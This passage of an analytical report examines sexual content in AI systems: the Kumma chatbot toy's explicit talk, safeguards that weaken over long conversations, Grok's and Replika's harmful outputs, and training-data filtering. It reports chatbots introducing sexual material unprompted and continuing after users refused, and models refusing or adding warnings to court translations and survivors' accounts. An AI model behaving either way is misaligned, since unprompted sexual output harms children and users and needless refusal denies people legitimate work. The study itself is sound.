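Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a microphone and speaker inside. It sends what a child says over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply aloud. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had discussed sex in detail with the group's testers. FoloToy, the Singapore company that makes Kumma, ran it on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had been through full post-training. Latitude had fine-tuned AI Dungeon's model on stories that included rape, but nobody has reported that FoloToy fine-tuned Kumma's, so we need another explanation for what the bear said.

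### What the testers asked and what the bear added

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with chatbots, but one could not stay online long enough to test. They asked the other three about sex, drugs, violence and dangerous household objects, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

| Toy | Age setting | Mature topics early in a conversation | Mature topics in long conversations |
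|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | None available | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject | Discussed many explicit sexual subjects |
| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket | 5 | Usually said it wasn't sure and changed the subject | Kept to clear limits |
| Miko 3, a small robot | 5 | Usually told the user to ask a grown-up | Remembered a few prompts at most, so no long conversation developed |

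In one long conversation, a tester talked with Kumma about a children's cartoon and ideas for a date, then mentioned kink. The bear replied with general points about trust and consent, as a sex educator might. When the tester asked for examples, it listed five kinds of kink and asked which the tester would find most fun. In another conversation, the tester raised several sexual subjects and pressed for more. The bear itself brought up spanking and sexual role-play modelled on school and family relationships, and the tester then asked it to elaborate.

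The testers brought up sex, but Kumma introduced some of the most disturbing material itself. Its answers to direct questions were mostly correct but unsuitable for a children's toy. Its own suggestions were closer to unprompted generation, although the conversation was already about sex. Murray and colleagues do not describe Kumma raising sex in an unrelated conversation, as AI Dungeon did with the player who mounted a dragon.

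Kumma's follow-up questions probably made things worse. All three toys prompted users to keep talking, and Kumma did so by asking about whatever the user had just mentioned. Questions that are pleasant in a conversation about dinosaurs invite a child to go further when the topic is sex.

FoloToy's chief executive, Wang Le, objected that the testers had used words that children would not, according to Newsmax's *AI Toys Look for Bright Side After Troubled Start* (2026). Murray and colleagues largely concede this, but add that a child might still use such a word. A child could easily pick one up from an older sibling. Wang's objection is one reason the tests can't be used to estimate how often a child at play would hear anything sexual. The testers also presented their transcripts as a sample and noted that the toys often answered the same question differently.

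Most of what Kumma described was consensual sex between adults. A plush cat called Pixie-Paw, sold for children as young as three, talked more directly about sexual violence. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, describes an NBC News investigation in which the cat told testers about the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, including the rapes, and defined gang rape. The examples he gives are factual, and a secondary-school student might need them for an essay. A developer who tried to prevent those answers by filtering the cat's training data would have to remove news and history as well as any pornography.

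### Why the limits gave way

OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets toy companies build its models into products for much younger children. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that its policies require those companies to keep minors safe, and that it offers them tools to detect harmful content. It is not known whether FoloToy used these tools.

The model probably had some indication that it was talking to a child, although Kumma had no age setting and FoloToy's website gave no age range. When the testers switched the bear to a model from the French company Mistral, the toy called the user "little buddy" while explaining how to strike a match. FoloToy had presumably written instructions about speaking to a child, and the model followed them more in its tone than in what it said.

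The length of the conversation mattered too. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. PIRG found the same pattern when it tested seven toys in 2026. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, describes two of them in KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Both initially treated the user as a child but later stopped, the Alilo bunny after about 20 minutes and the GoLabs panda after 30 to 40.

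This could happen in at least two ways. First, the instructions may lose influence as the conversation grows, because they usually come at the start of the text the model receives and the conversation follows. At 150 words a minute, or roughly 200 tokens, a 40-minute conversation adds 8,000 tokens. Instructions of 300 tokens then make up less than 4% of the text, and the recent sexual exchanges may influence the next reply more than the instructions do. Second, the toy's software may cut off the oldest text, including the instructions, to save money. GPT-4o can read about 128,000 tokens at once, enough for more than ten hours of talk, so if the instructions disappeared within 20 minutes from a toy using a model like that, the toy's software would be the likely cause. A toy maker could fix that fault in an afternoon by sending the instructions again with every request, but the first problem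 is harder to fix.

The panda also had long-term memory and could resume a conversation a month later. Once its limits had weakened, turning it off and on again did not restore them. A young child might therefore pick up the toy and continue a conversation in which an older brother had spent an evening weakening its limits.

Nobody had checked these products thoroughly before they went on sale. Futurism's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that PIRG applied for developer access to several companies' models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked whether the planned product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes for each.

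### Suspension, relaunch and retests

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after the report came out, and FoloToy withdrew Kumma and its other AI toys. *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) reports that the bear was back on sale by the end of November, after what FoloToy called a rigorous review. PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer explained kink or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (December 2025). In PIRG's 2026 tests, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for a long time, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

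We can't tell whether a new model or stricter filters improved Kumma, because the filters changed and it's unclear which model the toy was using. Wang said that FoloToy had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and added many more words to its filters, according to Swissinfo's *Brinquedos com IA provocam polêmica e fabricantes prometem reforçar segurança*. But in late 2025 the news agency AFP found a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, named on FoloToy's website. By March 2026 FoloToy was advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI maintained that the company's access was still revoked.

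Other makers had less success. Alilo's toy bunny gave sexually explicit answers in 2025. The company promised a detailed review, but the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates media for families, judged 27% of the outputs in its toy tests unsuitable for children, although every product had guardrails. That figure includes outputs about self-harm and drugs as well as sex, and depends heavily on what the testers chose to ask.

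### Which remedy would have worked?

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants to prohibit AI toys, partly blames training. On its page *AI is not a Toy*, it lists among the risks that the data behind AI is not always appropriate for children. Kumma could hardly have listed sexual practices if GPT-4o had not been trained on text about them, but differences in pretraining data don't explain why some toys failed and others didn't. Murray and colleagues believe that at least three of the four toys they bought relied partly on some version of OpenAI's technology. The rocket kept to its limits, unlike the bear, though both probably used models trained on much the same web. The relaunched Kumma also passed its tests with a commercial model that had almost certainly been trained on text about sex.

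FoloToy could not have changed the pretraining data, and OpenAI had good reason not to, because the same model answers adults' questions about sex and consent. Filtering out sexual content would also not have prevented the other half of PIRG's findings, in which Kumma told testers that knives are usually in a kitchen drawer or a block on the counter. A model can learn that from recipes or detective stories.

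**A model made for children** is a more serious proposal. A toy doesn't need to discuss case law or explain sexual practices, so its maker could accept gaps in its knowledge that would be unacceptable in a general assistant. A model with those gaps also depends less on instructions that weaken over time. Hello Barbie, a doll released in 2015, was more restricted still. It chose its replies from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, so it could say only what they had approved, but it couldn't answer most of a child's questions.

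However, children sometimes disclose abuse. If a girl tells her bear that an uncle touches her at night, a model trained only on cheerful stories may respond with something cheerful. The experiments on toxic text suggest that a model needs real examples of abuse to recognise it. A toy maker could train a separate classifier on such examples to detect likely disclosures and trigger a reply written by child-protection specialists. The talking model could then be trained without those examples. None of the toy makers is known to have built such a system, and it would cost far more than renting a finished model.

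Clearer instructions are easy to write, and Kumma evidently needed some, starting with the user's age. But they are not enough alone, because the panda and the bunny appeared to identify the user as a child and still stopped taking that into account.

A **guardrail** can judge each reply separately, so an hour of sexual conversation need not make it less effective. It can also be much stricter in a toy than in a tool for lawyers or counsellors, because refusing too often only makes a toy less fun. FoloToy's longer word list is the most basic kind of guardrail, and AI Dungeon's players showed that a model's euphemisms easily get past such a list. A classifier that checks the whole reply should do better.

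Even a good guardrail works best with a limit on the length of conversations. Suppose that late in a provocative conversation one reply in five is unsuitable, and that the guardrail misses 5% of those. Each reply then has a 1% chance of being unsuitable and getting through. Over an hour with 60 replies, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%,

while over ten replies it is about 10%. The real benefit of stopping early would be greater, because the model is less likely to produce such replies at the beginning. Miko 3 had this protection more or less by accident, since it forgot nearly everything between prompts. The Turkish company Elaves has planned it deliberately for a language-learning toy, with time-limited conversations that reset regularly, as Newsmax reports.

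I would rank a strict guardrail first, combined with short conversations and an age stated in every request. That combination addresses the fault that PIRG found, and a small company can afford it. A child-specific model would protect children better if someone paid for it. In an Ars Technica article excerpted by SoylentNews (2026), Cross also regards the sexual content as fixable. She is more troubled by toys that work too well and present themselves as a child's best friend.

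Lawmakers and shops have mostly chosen to keep the toys away from children. California has enacted a four-year moratorium on making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. New York's governor has signed a five-year ban on selling toys with AI chatbots, which takes effect 90 days after signing, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons*. A proposed federal law would also ban chatbots in toys, according to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*. In December 2026 Amazon was removing most such toys from its US site and had begun to require advance approval. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* lists Miko and Curio among the brands removed, although their toys had handled sexual topics fairly well in 2025. These measures also respond to worries about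 privacy and emotional attachment, which no change to the training data would settle.

### Grok, companion chatbots and an image request

Sexual violence has also turned up in products for adults. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is unrelated to Curio's rocket, responded to users' requests by posting graphic descriptions on X of the rape of a real, named man. xAI had recently told the bot not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. In its public apology, the company blamed a change to the code around the bot, which for 16 hours had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts it answered. It said that the underlying model was not the cause. If so, this is unusually direct evidence that instructions alone can bring out behaviour that is otherwise suppressed. Knowing the reader's age would not have helped, because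 the victim was neither the user nor the intended reader. The bot needed a firm rule against sexual violence involving real people, whoever asked.

Companion chatbots play a friend or partner, and their users may be adults who don't want sex in the conversation. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, examined 35,105 negative reviews of the companion app Replika and found 800 that described sexual harassment by the chatbot. Some users reported that it continued after they told it to stop. Those 800 are 2.3% of the negative reviews, so the share of all users affected could be much lower, or higher if most people who were upset never wrote a review. The chatbot started the sexual exchange in these cases, so the failure is more clearly unprompted than Kumma's. An age check wouldn't prevent these conversations when the user is an adult. Post-training and product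 design need to make the chatbot find out what each user wants and, above all, stop when the user refuses.

The BBC reported in June 2026 that a harmless-looking request for an image had produced sexualised gore. A guardrail that checks only requests is of little use in such a case, but one that checks the finished picture could still block it. The argument for filtering the training data is also stronger for images than it was for Kumma, because in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment the sexual content of the generated pictures followed that of the training pictures unusually closely. Even their strictest filter did not eliminate unsafe pictures, however, so a developer would also need to check the output.

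## Court records and survivors' accounts: what systems need this text for

A model that never discusses sexual violence is useless to a court clerk who has to translate a rape judgment, or to a survivor writing a statement for the police. A toy maker, though, loses little by keeping the subject out of every conversation. Courts publish many documents about such cases and have long experience deciding which parts the public should see.

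### The Pile of Law

*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) collects about 256 gigabytes of English legal text from 35 sources. Its roughly ten million documents include court opinions and filings, statutes, contracts, hearings of the US Congress and decisions on veterans' benefits. Opinions from CourtListener, a free archive of US cases, make up nearly a third of the collection by size.

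*The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) found 15,307 CourtListener opinions on sexual offences from January 2015 to November 2020 by searching the opinions' introductions for the legal names of offences. These were over a third of all the opinions on crimes against persons, and the archive goes back much further. In such opinions, judges set out the facts, state the rule and explain how they applied it. A model trained only on summaries of the law might be able to define consent, but it would have had few examples of judges deciding whether someone had consented.

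Henderson and colleagues note that professional rules forbid lawyers and judges from using open slurs but allow subtler prejudice, and that some lawyers may feel obliged to use stereotypes when defending a client accused of sexual assault. Training data drawn from court records will therefore also include arguments that blame the victim. This is a reason to keep whole opinions instead of scattered passages, since the court often answers these arguments elsewhere in the opinion.

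The collection also includes questions and answers from two Reddit forums on legal advice, which the researchers added for their plain English. To reduce the risk of bad advice, they filtered these heavily and dropped any post flagged by the classifier profanity-check. A survivor's post describing an assault in blunt words may well be missing from the part of the collection that most resembles what ordinary people ask.

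### Removing names and keeping facts

US courts generally let people who allege sexual assault use a pseudonym such as "Jane Doe", but they apply their rules on pseudonyms and sealing inconsistently. In Canada, a judge can seal the records of certain sexual offence cases. German courts leave all identifying information out of published judgments, and nearly every legal system that Henderson and colleagues compared hides the names of minors.

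Developers can redact the victim's name, address and date of birth from a document and keep the account and the court's reasoning, rather than delete the whole document. Redaction reduces the most harmful kind of regurgitation, in which a model identifies a real victim to a stranger, but it does not stop a model from writing a violent scene in the wrong place.

Crude redaction can ruin a legal text. If a program removed every name from "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote", the reader would not know which case or judge was meant. Henderson and colleagues therefore left the courts' text mostly unchanged, and suggested that programs could learn from the courts which names to hide.

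They tried this on US immigration appeal decisions, some of which replace the applicant's name with initials. After masking all references to the applicant, they trained a small model to predict from a single paragraph whether the decision used initials. It achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 80%. The researchers then added a sentence to short biographies of other people. The model was more likely to recommend a pseudonym if the sentence mentioned torture or an asylum claim, and less likely if it mentioned a crime. This broadly matches the official rules.

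This shows that a model can learn when courts hide names, but victims need much more reliable protection. Suppose that a judgment names the victim 30 times and a program misses each mention with a probability of 1%. The chance that her name survives somewhere is

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

It is safer to decide once for the whole judgment whether to replace a name and then replace every occurrence, although misspellings and nicknames may still get through. Other people's names can also identify a victim. US courts publish the names of adult defendants, so if a man is convicted of abusing his only daughter, his name identifies her.

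### Toxicity scores for court rulings

Redacting a judgment doesn't help if a toxicity filter has already deleted it. Henderson and colleagues ran four classifiers on US Supreme Court rulings about civil rights. Judgments about sexual violence raise the same problem, because a court often has to quote or describe what it condemns. The table gives the classifiers' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one sentence from each of three rulings.

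| Ruling | Content of the sentence | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | Denies citizenship to a descendant of enslaved Africans | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | Describes a ban on interracial marriage that the court struck down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | Says that the majority needs no protection against discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

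All four classifiers rated the sentence from *Loving* as more toxic than the one from *Dred Scott*, one of the most racist decisions in US history. A filter that removed everything scoring above 0.5 would delete the *Loving* sentence with any of the four classifiers, but would delete the *Dred Scott* sentence only with ToxiGen. The researchers picked these sentences to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs. A judgment that quotes a rapist's threats would probably score at least as high as the *Loving* sentence.

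The score also depends on how much text the classifier sees at once. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen had rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each. The scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points on average. Some of this drop is expected because the sentences were chosen for their high scores, and sometimes the added text showed that the sentence was a quotation. But scores also fell sharply for some plainly racist passages. A filter that deletes a document because of one bad sentence would remove most long rape judgments, but scoring long passages instead might let real abuse through.

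### Old books and newspapers

Historical records are even harder to filter. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) worked with Common Corpus, a very large collection of public-domain text, mostly from 18th- and 19th-century books and periodicals. A classifier trained on modern web pages gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, and words such as "fear" and "army" also affected its scores. Scanning errors can make such classifiers even less accurate. Word lists also fail on these texts. In one set of newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a female animal, while newspapers of the period often called a rape an "outrage", which a modern list of obscene words would miss.

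Arnett and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier, Celadon. It scores a text from 0 to 3 for violence and for each of four kinds of prejudice: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. Texts with low totals stay as they are. Those with a total of 4 to 6, or with a 3 in one category and 0 in the rest, get a content warning written by a language model. Those with a total of 7 or more go to the language model for possible rewriting. The researchers set these thresholds leniently because public-domain text is scarce and its historical context matters.

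Under these rules, a plain account of an assault would usually remain unchanged, because violence alone can add at most 3 points. But a slaveholder's letter about raping an enslaved woman might score 3 for violence, 2 for contempt for women and 2 for racism, for a total of 7. The model would then rewrite the letter to remove the prejudice, even though the prejudice is part of the evidence. Rewriting would most affect records in which several kinds of abuse occurred together, as they did under slavery. A content warning is much better for such records because it adds an explanation and leaves the evidence intact.

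Celadon's scores also call for some caution. It was trained on labels from Meta's Llama 3.1, and people annotated only about 15 passages to check the method. Llama was very sensitive to any description of violence, even though objective descriptions were supposed to score 0.

### The Gemini update of May 2025

In May 2025 Google released a new preview version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, had built apps on Gemini that turned survivors' accounts of sexual violence into structured reports for legal use. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* summarises what he told The Register, a technology news site. He said the new version refused to process such accounts even though he had set Google's adjustable filters to allow them. He also said that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the apps, and that some got stuck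 during interviews with clients. Users of another developer's app, for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse, had begun getting messages that their experiences were too explicit.

*You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a post on Google's developer forum apparently by Darcy, describes flat refusals and "hollow boilerplate". Google confirmed that it knew of the report but had not explained the change when Techzine published its article.

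The evidence comes mainly from one developer, who gave no refusal rates and was negotiating a large contract with Google. Someone on the forum pointed out that Google intended the preview for testing, not for finished products. But other developers complained that Google had silently redirected requests for an older version to the new one, so a developer could have received the new model without choosing it.

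If Darcy's account is right, the fault lay in refusal training or a guardrail, not in the pretraining data, so the episode is poor evidence against filtering that data. The apps had worked until the update, and a model that knew too little about sexual violence would more likely have written a poor report than refused to write one. The survivor also supplied the facts, and the *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that even a filtered model can use facts in its prompt.

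This case shows that people rely on general models to process very explicit accounts, and that a refusal can interrupt someone who is describing an assault for the first time. It also shows the limits of settings. Switching off Google's adjustable filters did not help, possibly because they are separate from the model's own training. A company can quickly reverse a bad update by restoring the old version, but if it had removed the subject from the pretraining data, it would have to train a new model.

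### Refusals in courts and archives

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues tested models for this work in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026). They searched more than 15,000 of the court's criminal rulings with a multilingual edition of the word list used to filter C4, and found 648 long paragraphs containing a listed word. Under C4's rule, any one of these would have excluded the whole ruling. They selected the 100 most severe paragraphs, 89 of which involved sexual content or minors, and gave each model 15,600 requests to translate or summarise them.

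| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to the summary | Added a warning to the translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Refusals would be rarer on ordinary rulings, since these passages were the worst from two decades of cases. But the warnings are a defect in court, because a translation that adds a comment on how horrific the events were is no longer faithful and might influence the person judging them.

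A lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the refusals. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of translations of the same passages into German. The result also varied when the researchers repeated a request, so a clerk could sometimes succeed by trying again.

Telling a small model that the user works for a court can make it refuse more often. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, asked four models with about 8 billion weights to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, which were not limited to sexual offences. When the request began by saying that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court, Llama 3.1's refusal rate in English rose from 18.8% to 69.0%, and Apertus's in French rose from 1.1% to 19.3%. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 refused at most 0.5% of requests either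 way.

In Wuhrmann and colleagues' study, by contrast, a one-sentence description of the court roughly halved refusals by the larger Llama model. The two studies used different models and wording and put the description in different places, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A court evidently has to test its own model with its own instructions, in every language it uses.

Missing sentences can be as serious as refusals, because in an asylum case the missing sentence might be the one that describes the rape. In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the memoirs of Osman Agha, an Ottoman prisoner of war who finished writing them in 1724. Google's safety filter left 23% of the 755 sentences untranslated after two attempts. It also blocked 19% of the sentences in a German version, so the rarity of Ottoman Turkish was not the main cause. Tekgürler warns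 that the same thing could happen to accounts by modern victims of war.

Some guardrails behave somewhat like word lists. In Stranisci and colleagues' audit, two of the three guardrails agreed moderately well with the C4 list (kappa of about 0.5). All three flagged sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men. Llama Guard's rates were 30.1% and 19.4%, although the sample was far from typical of ordinary text.

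Models' safeguards can also interfere with research on violence. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, used two small Llama models to identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. The best runs found all 11 main themes that human researchers had identified. But on average only 10% of the models' themes matched a human one, and the safeguards erased a substantial part of what the men had said.

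### Could specialist systems do this work?

Supporters of exclusion can reply that courts and crisis services should have their own models, trained on this text, while developers leave it out of general ones. Cost does not rule this out for narrow tasks. Henderson and colleagues trained a legal model in about two weeks on a 30-gigabyte sample of their collection. It scored 75.0 on a test of legal reasoning, against 71.3 for a general model of the same type and size. A smaller model trained only on case law scored 78.5.

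Specialist training can also help with survivors' questions. *Classifying the Information Needs of Survivors of Domestic Violence* compared how well models sorted 144 online posts by what the writer needed. Across the eight categories combined, GPT-4 identified the need correctly in 73% of posts, and a fine-tuned Llama model with only 7 billion weights in 83%. Both did badly on the 17 posts about how to report or document abuse, the need closest to the one Darcy's apps served. GPT-4 recognised 2 and the Llama model 3.

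These models only sort text or fill in missing words. A system that turns a distressed person's account into a clear statement needs a broad command of language, so its developer would normally start from a general model and train it further. If that model's pretraining had excluded sexual violence, the extra training might not fully fill the gap, as happened with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. A gap that is hard to fill is useful against someone who wants to build a weapon, but it would be an obstacle for a crisis centre with a small budget.

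The larger difficulty is that many survivors will not start with a specialist system, though some exist. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) mentions two chatbots for survivors of partner violence, Aimee and Ruth, and reports that the US National Domestic Violence Hotline now recommends Ruth. But according to *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), people whose partners abuse them through phones, accounts or other technology mostly turn to search engines and forums, where they already encounter text from language models. Someone who doesn't yet think of what happened to her as rape has no reason to look for a rape-support tool, and may instead ask a general chatbot about her relationship or an injury.

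A general model has to recognise possible abuse before it can refer anyone to a specialist, and strict toxicity filtering can weaken that ability. Suppose 900 of 1,000 survivors first ask a general model and the other 100 go straight to a specialist. If filtering lowered the share of cases the general model recognised from 80% to 70%, the model would miss another 90 people, nearly as many as went straight to a specialist.

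But models need more than this text in their training data to give good advice. Experts assessed four models' answers to survivors' questions about technology-facilitated abuse. They judged 81% ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings. Some incomplete answers may still have helped, but a missing warning can be dangerous, for example if a survivor removes a tracking app and the abuser notices. Developers would also need to fine-tune general models on answers from people who work with survivors.

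## What developers and regulators have decided to exclude

The developers discussed here have mostly removed pornography, explicit images and illegal material from their training data. None reports trying to remove every description of sexual violence from a general model's training data. Their decisions depend on whether anyone may legally possess the material, what the model is for, who will be able to run and alter it, and how far the developer trusts post-training to correct the model's behaviour.

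### Sexual abuse material involving children

Possessing images or videos of children being sexually abused is a crime in the United States and most other countries, so a developer can't keep them even if they would improve a model or a classifier. A lawyer for survivors quoted in Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) stresses that the US law applies to technology companies as it does to anyone else.

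Court judgments that describe child abuse and adults' memoirs of childhood abuse are normally lawful to hold. The reasons for keeping other court records and testimony apply to them too. Some countries ban written pornography about children as well as images, so developers have to check the law on both.

Developers find known abuse images by hash matching. A program computes a short code, or hash, from each file and compares it with the codes of files that child-protection organisations have already identified. Developers don't need their own collection of such images to do this, but the method misses anything that nobody has reported.

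The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, and 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explains that Amazon's reports were hash matches to known abuse material in data gathered for AI training. Amazon removed the files before training, as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports, but did not tell child-safety officials where they came from. NCMEC could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports. Deleting a file keeps it out of the model but does little to help the child in it unless investigators also learn its source. NCMEC received more than 12,000 other reports of abuse material in AI training data from sources besides Amazon.

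In August 2026 an anonymous survivor sued xAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. She alleges that Grok drew on images of her abuse, which have circulated online for nearly two decades, to generate new ones, according to AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* reports that the complaint also alleges xAI trained Grok on abuse material and then on images Grok had generated. xAI's parent company did not immediately respond to AFP. In a separate lawsuit, xAI said it had made more than 73,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026.

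New images of the plaintiff would not by themselves prove the claim about training, because Grok can also alter a photograph that a user supplies. Searching the training data for her images would test the claim more directly. NCMEC identified her in the early 2000s, so hashes of those images presumably exist.

According to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, another suit makes a similar allegation about Stability AI, whose image models anyone can download. If that allegation is true, the company can't recall the copies people already have.

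### Erotic fiction and explicit images

Most pornography is legal, so developers have to decide for themselves whether to use it. For their dataset *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) downloaded and processed Literotica, a site where users post short erotic fiction, but then left it out. They had already decided against fan fiction because other sources were easier to obtain, so Literotica would have been their only source of short fiction, and they expected this to bias the models. They also thought the site's stories needed much more investigation and care than they had given other sources, and objected to the stereotyping in them, including racial fetishes.

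They did not mention the risk that a model would repeat the stories to someone who hadn't asked for them, but their worry about bias was similar. A model trained on no short stories except erotica may well turn other stories erotic, much as AI Dungeon did. Including fan fiction would have largely removed that worry, and they accepted that Literotica was probably usable for some tasks. They were choosing text for one general-purpose collection, and they kept books and court opinions in it.

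The same team left out the US Congressional Record because it contained a lot of extremely racist speech. I find this decision harder to defend, because the Record documents two centuries of legislative debate, and a model that will answer questions about history or law has more use for it than for erotica.

DeepMind used a simpler rule for its Gopher model. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), it dropped web pages that Google's search filter, SafeSearch, flagged as adult.

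OpenAI's reasons for filtering the training images of DALL-E 2 are much closer to the argument for exclusion. OpenAI warned that without the filter, the model would produce graphic or explicit images on request and might also return them for seemingly innocuous prompts. It trained classifiers to detect graphic violence and sexual content, starting from a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false alarms, because it is easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget what it has learned.

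The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, or at least ten million, and most of these broke none of OpenAI's rules. They also made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would now make up about 48% of their combined uses. A filter can evidently have a small average effect but a large one in a particular context. When OpenAI compared two versions of an earlier model, the unfiltered one produced more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", while the filtered one produced almost exclusively men.

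To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. A classifier estimated whether each image was more typical of the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and the weight was

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection would count four times (0.8 / 0.2). With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. But weighting only makes the remaining examples count more. If a text filter removed most pages on how to report a rape, extra weight on other pages about women would not restore that advice.

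Strict filtering made more sense for DALL-E 2 than it would for a chatbot. An image generator can do nearly everything its users want without being trained on images of sexual violence, and survivors don't rely on it for legal information.

### GPT-4 and Llama 2

OpenAI applied a narrower filter to text. For GPT-4, it used classifiers and a word list to find documents likely to contain "inappropriate erotic text content", and removed them before pretraining, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI did not define "inappropriate" or say how much it removed. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training collection, reviewed OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-4's data and found nothing on its size, quality filtering or the removal of duplicates. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filter also removed survivors' testimony.

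Most of OpenAI's effort went into post-training, which included teaching GPT-4 to distinguish between similar requests. OpenAI had its models turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones that were as close as possible to the originals, and checked that GPT-4 did not refuse the new versions. For example, a request for an explicit rape scene might become a request to explain how such scenes affect readers.

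OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that most of the company's effective measures come after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with "nuanced and context-specific harms". OpenAI still filtered GPT-4o's data for child abuse material, hateful content, violence and information about weapons of mass destruction. GPT-4o was the model behind Kumma, so the filters evidently left it with plenty of knowledge about sex. OpenAI also added a guardrail to GPT-4o's voice mode that blocked replies to spoken prompts containing erotic or violent language. That would help with a misused toy, but it might also block replies to a survivor describing an assault aloud.

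For Llama 2, Meta excluded some websites with a lot of personal information about private individuals but did no further filtering. According to *Llama 2* (2023), leaving the rest unfiltered would make the model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups, and let the chat version learn safe behaviour from fewer examples.

Longpre and colleagues' experiments support the first reason, since stricter filters made their models worse at recognising toxic text. C4's word list illustrates the second. For the third, Meta reports that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer safety examples, but it gives no figures for the comparison. Llama 2 needed only a few thousand written demonstrations of safe replies before Meta switched to reinforcement learning, but there is no filtered Llama 2 to compare it with. Maini and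 colleagues found that their filtered model complied with more harmful requests, which is consistent with Meta's claim.

Between 21% and 26% of the output from Meta's base models on ToxiGen prompts was toxic. This was no better than other models, and Meta speculated that the lack of filtering might be the reason. The comparison is too rough to show whether it was, because results can vary a good deal even within one family of models. Falcon, a rival family, scored 14.5% in its 7-billion-weight version and 23.4% in its 40-billion-weight version.

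Meta also estimated that only about 0.2% of its documents were toxic. This figure reveals little about sexual violence. The classifier had learned from ToxiGen's statements about minority groups, and Meta averaged its scores over all the lines of a document. Suppose that a page has 50 lines, of which five score 0.95 and the rest 0.02. Its average is

(5 × 0.95 + 45 × 0.02) / 50 ≈ 0.11,

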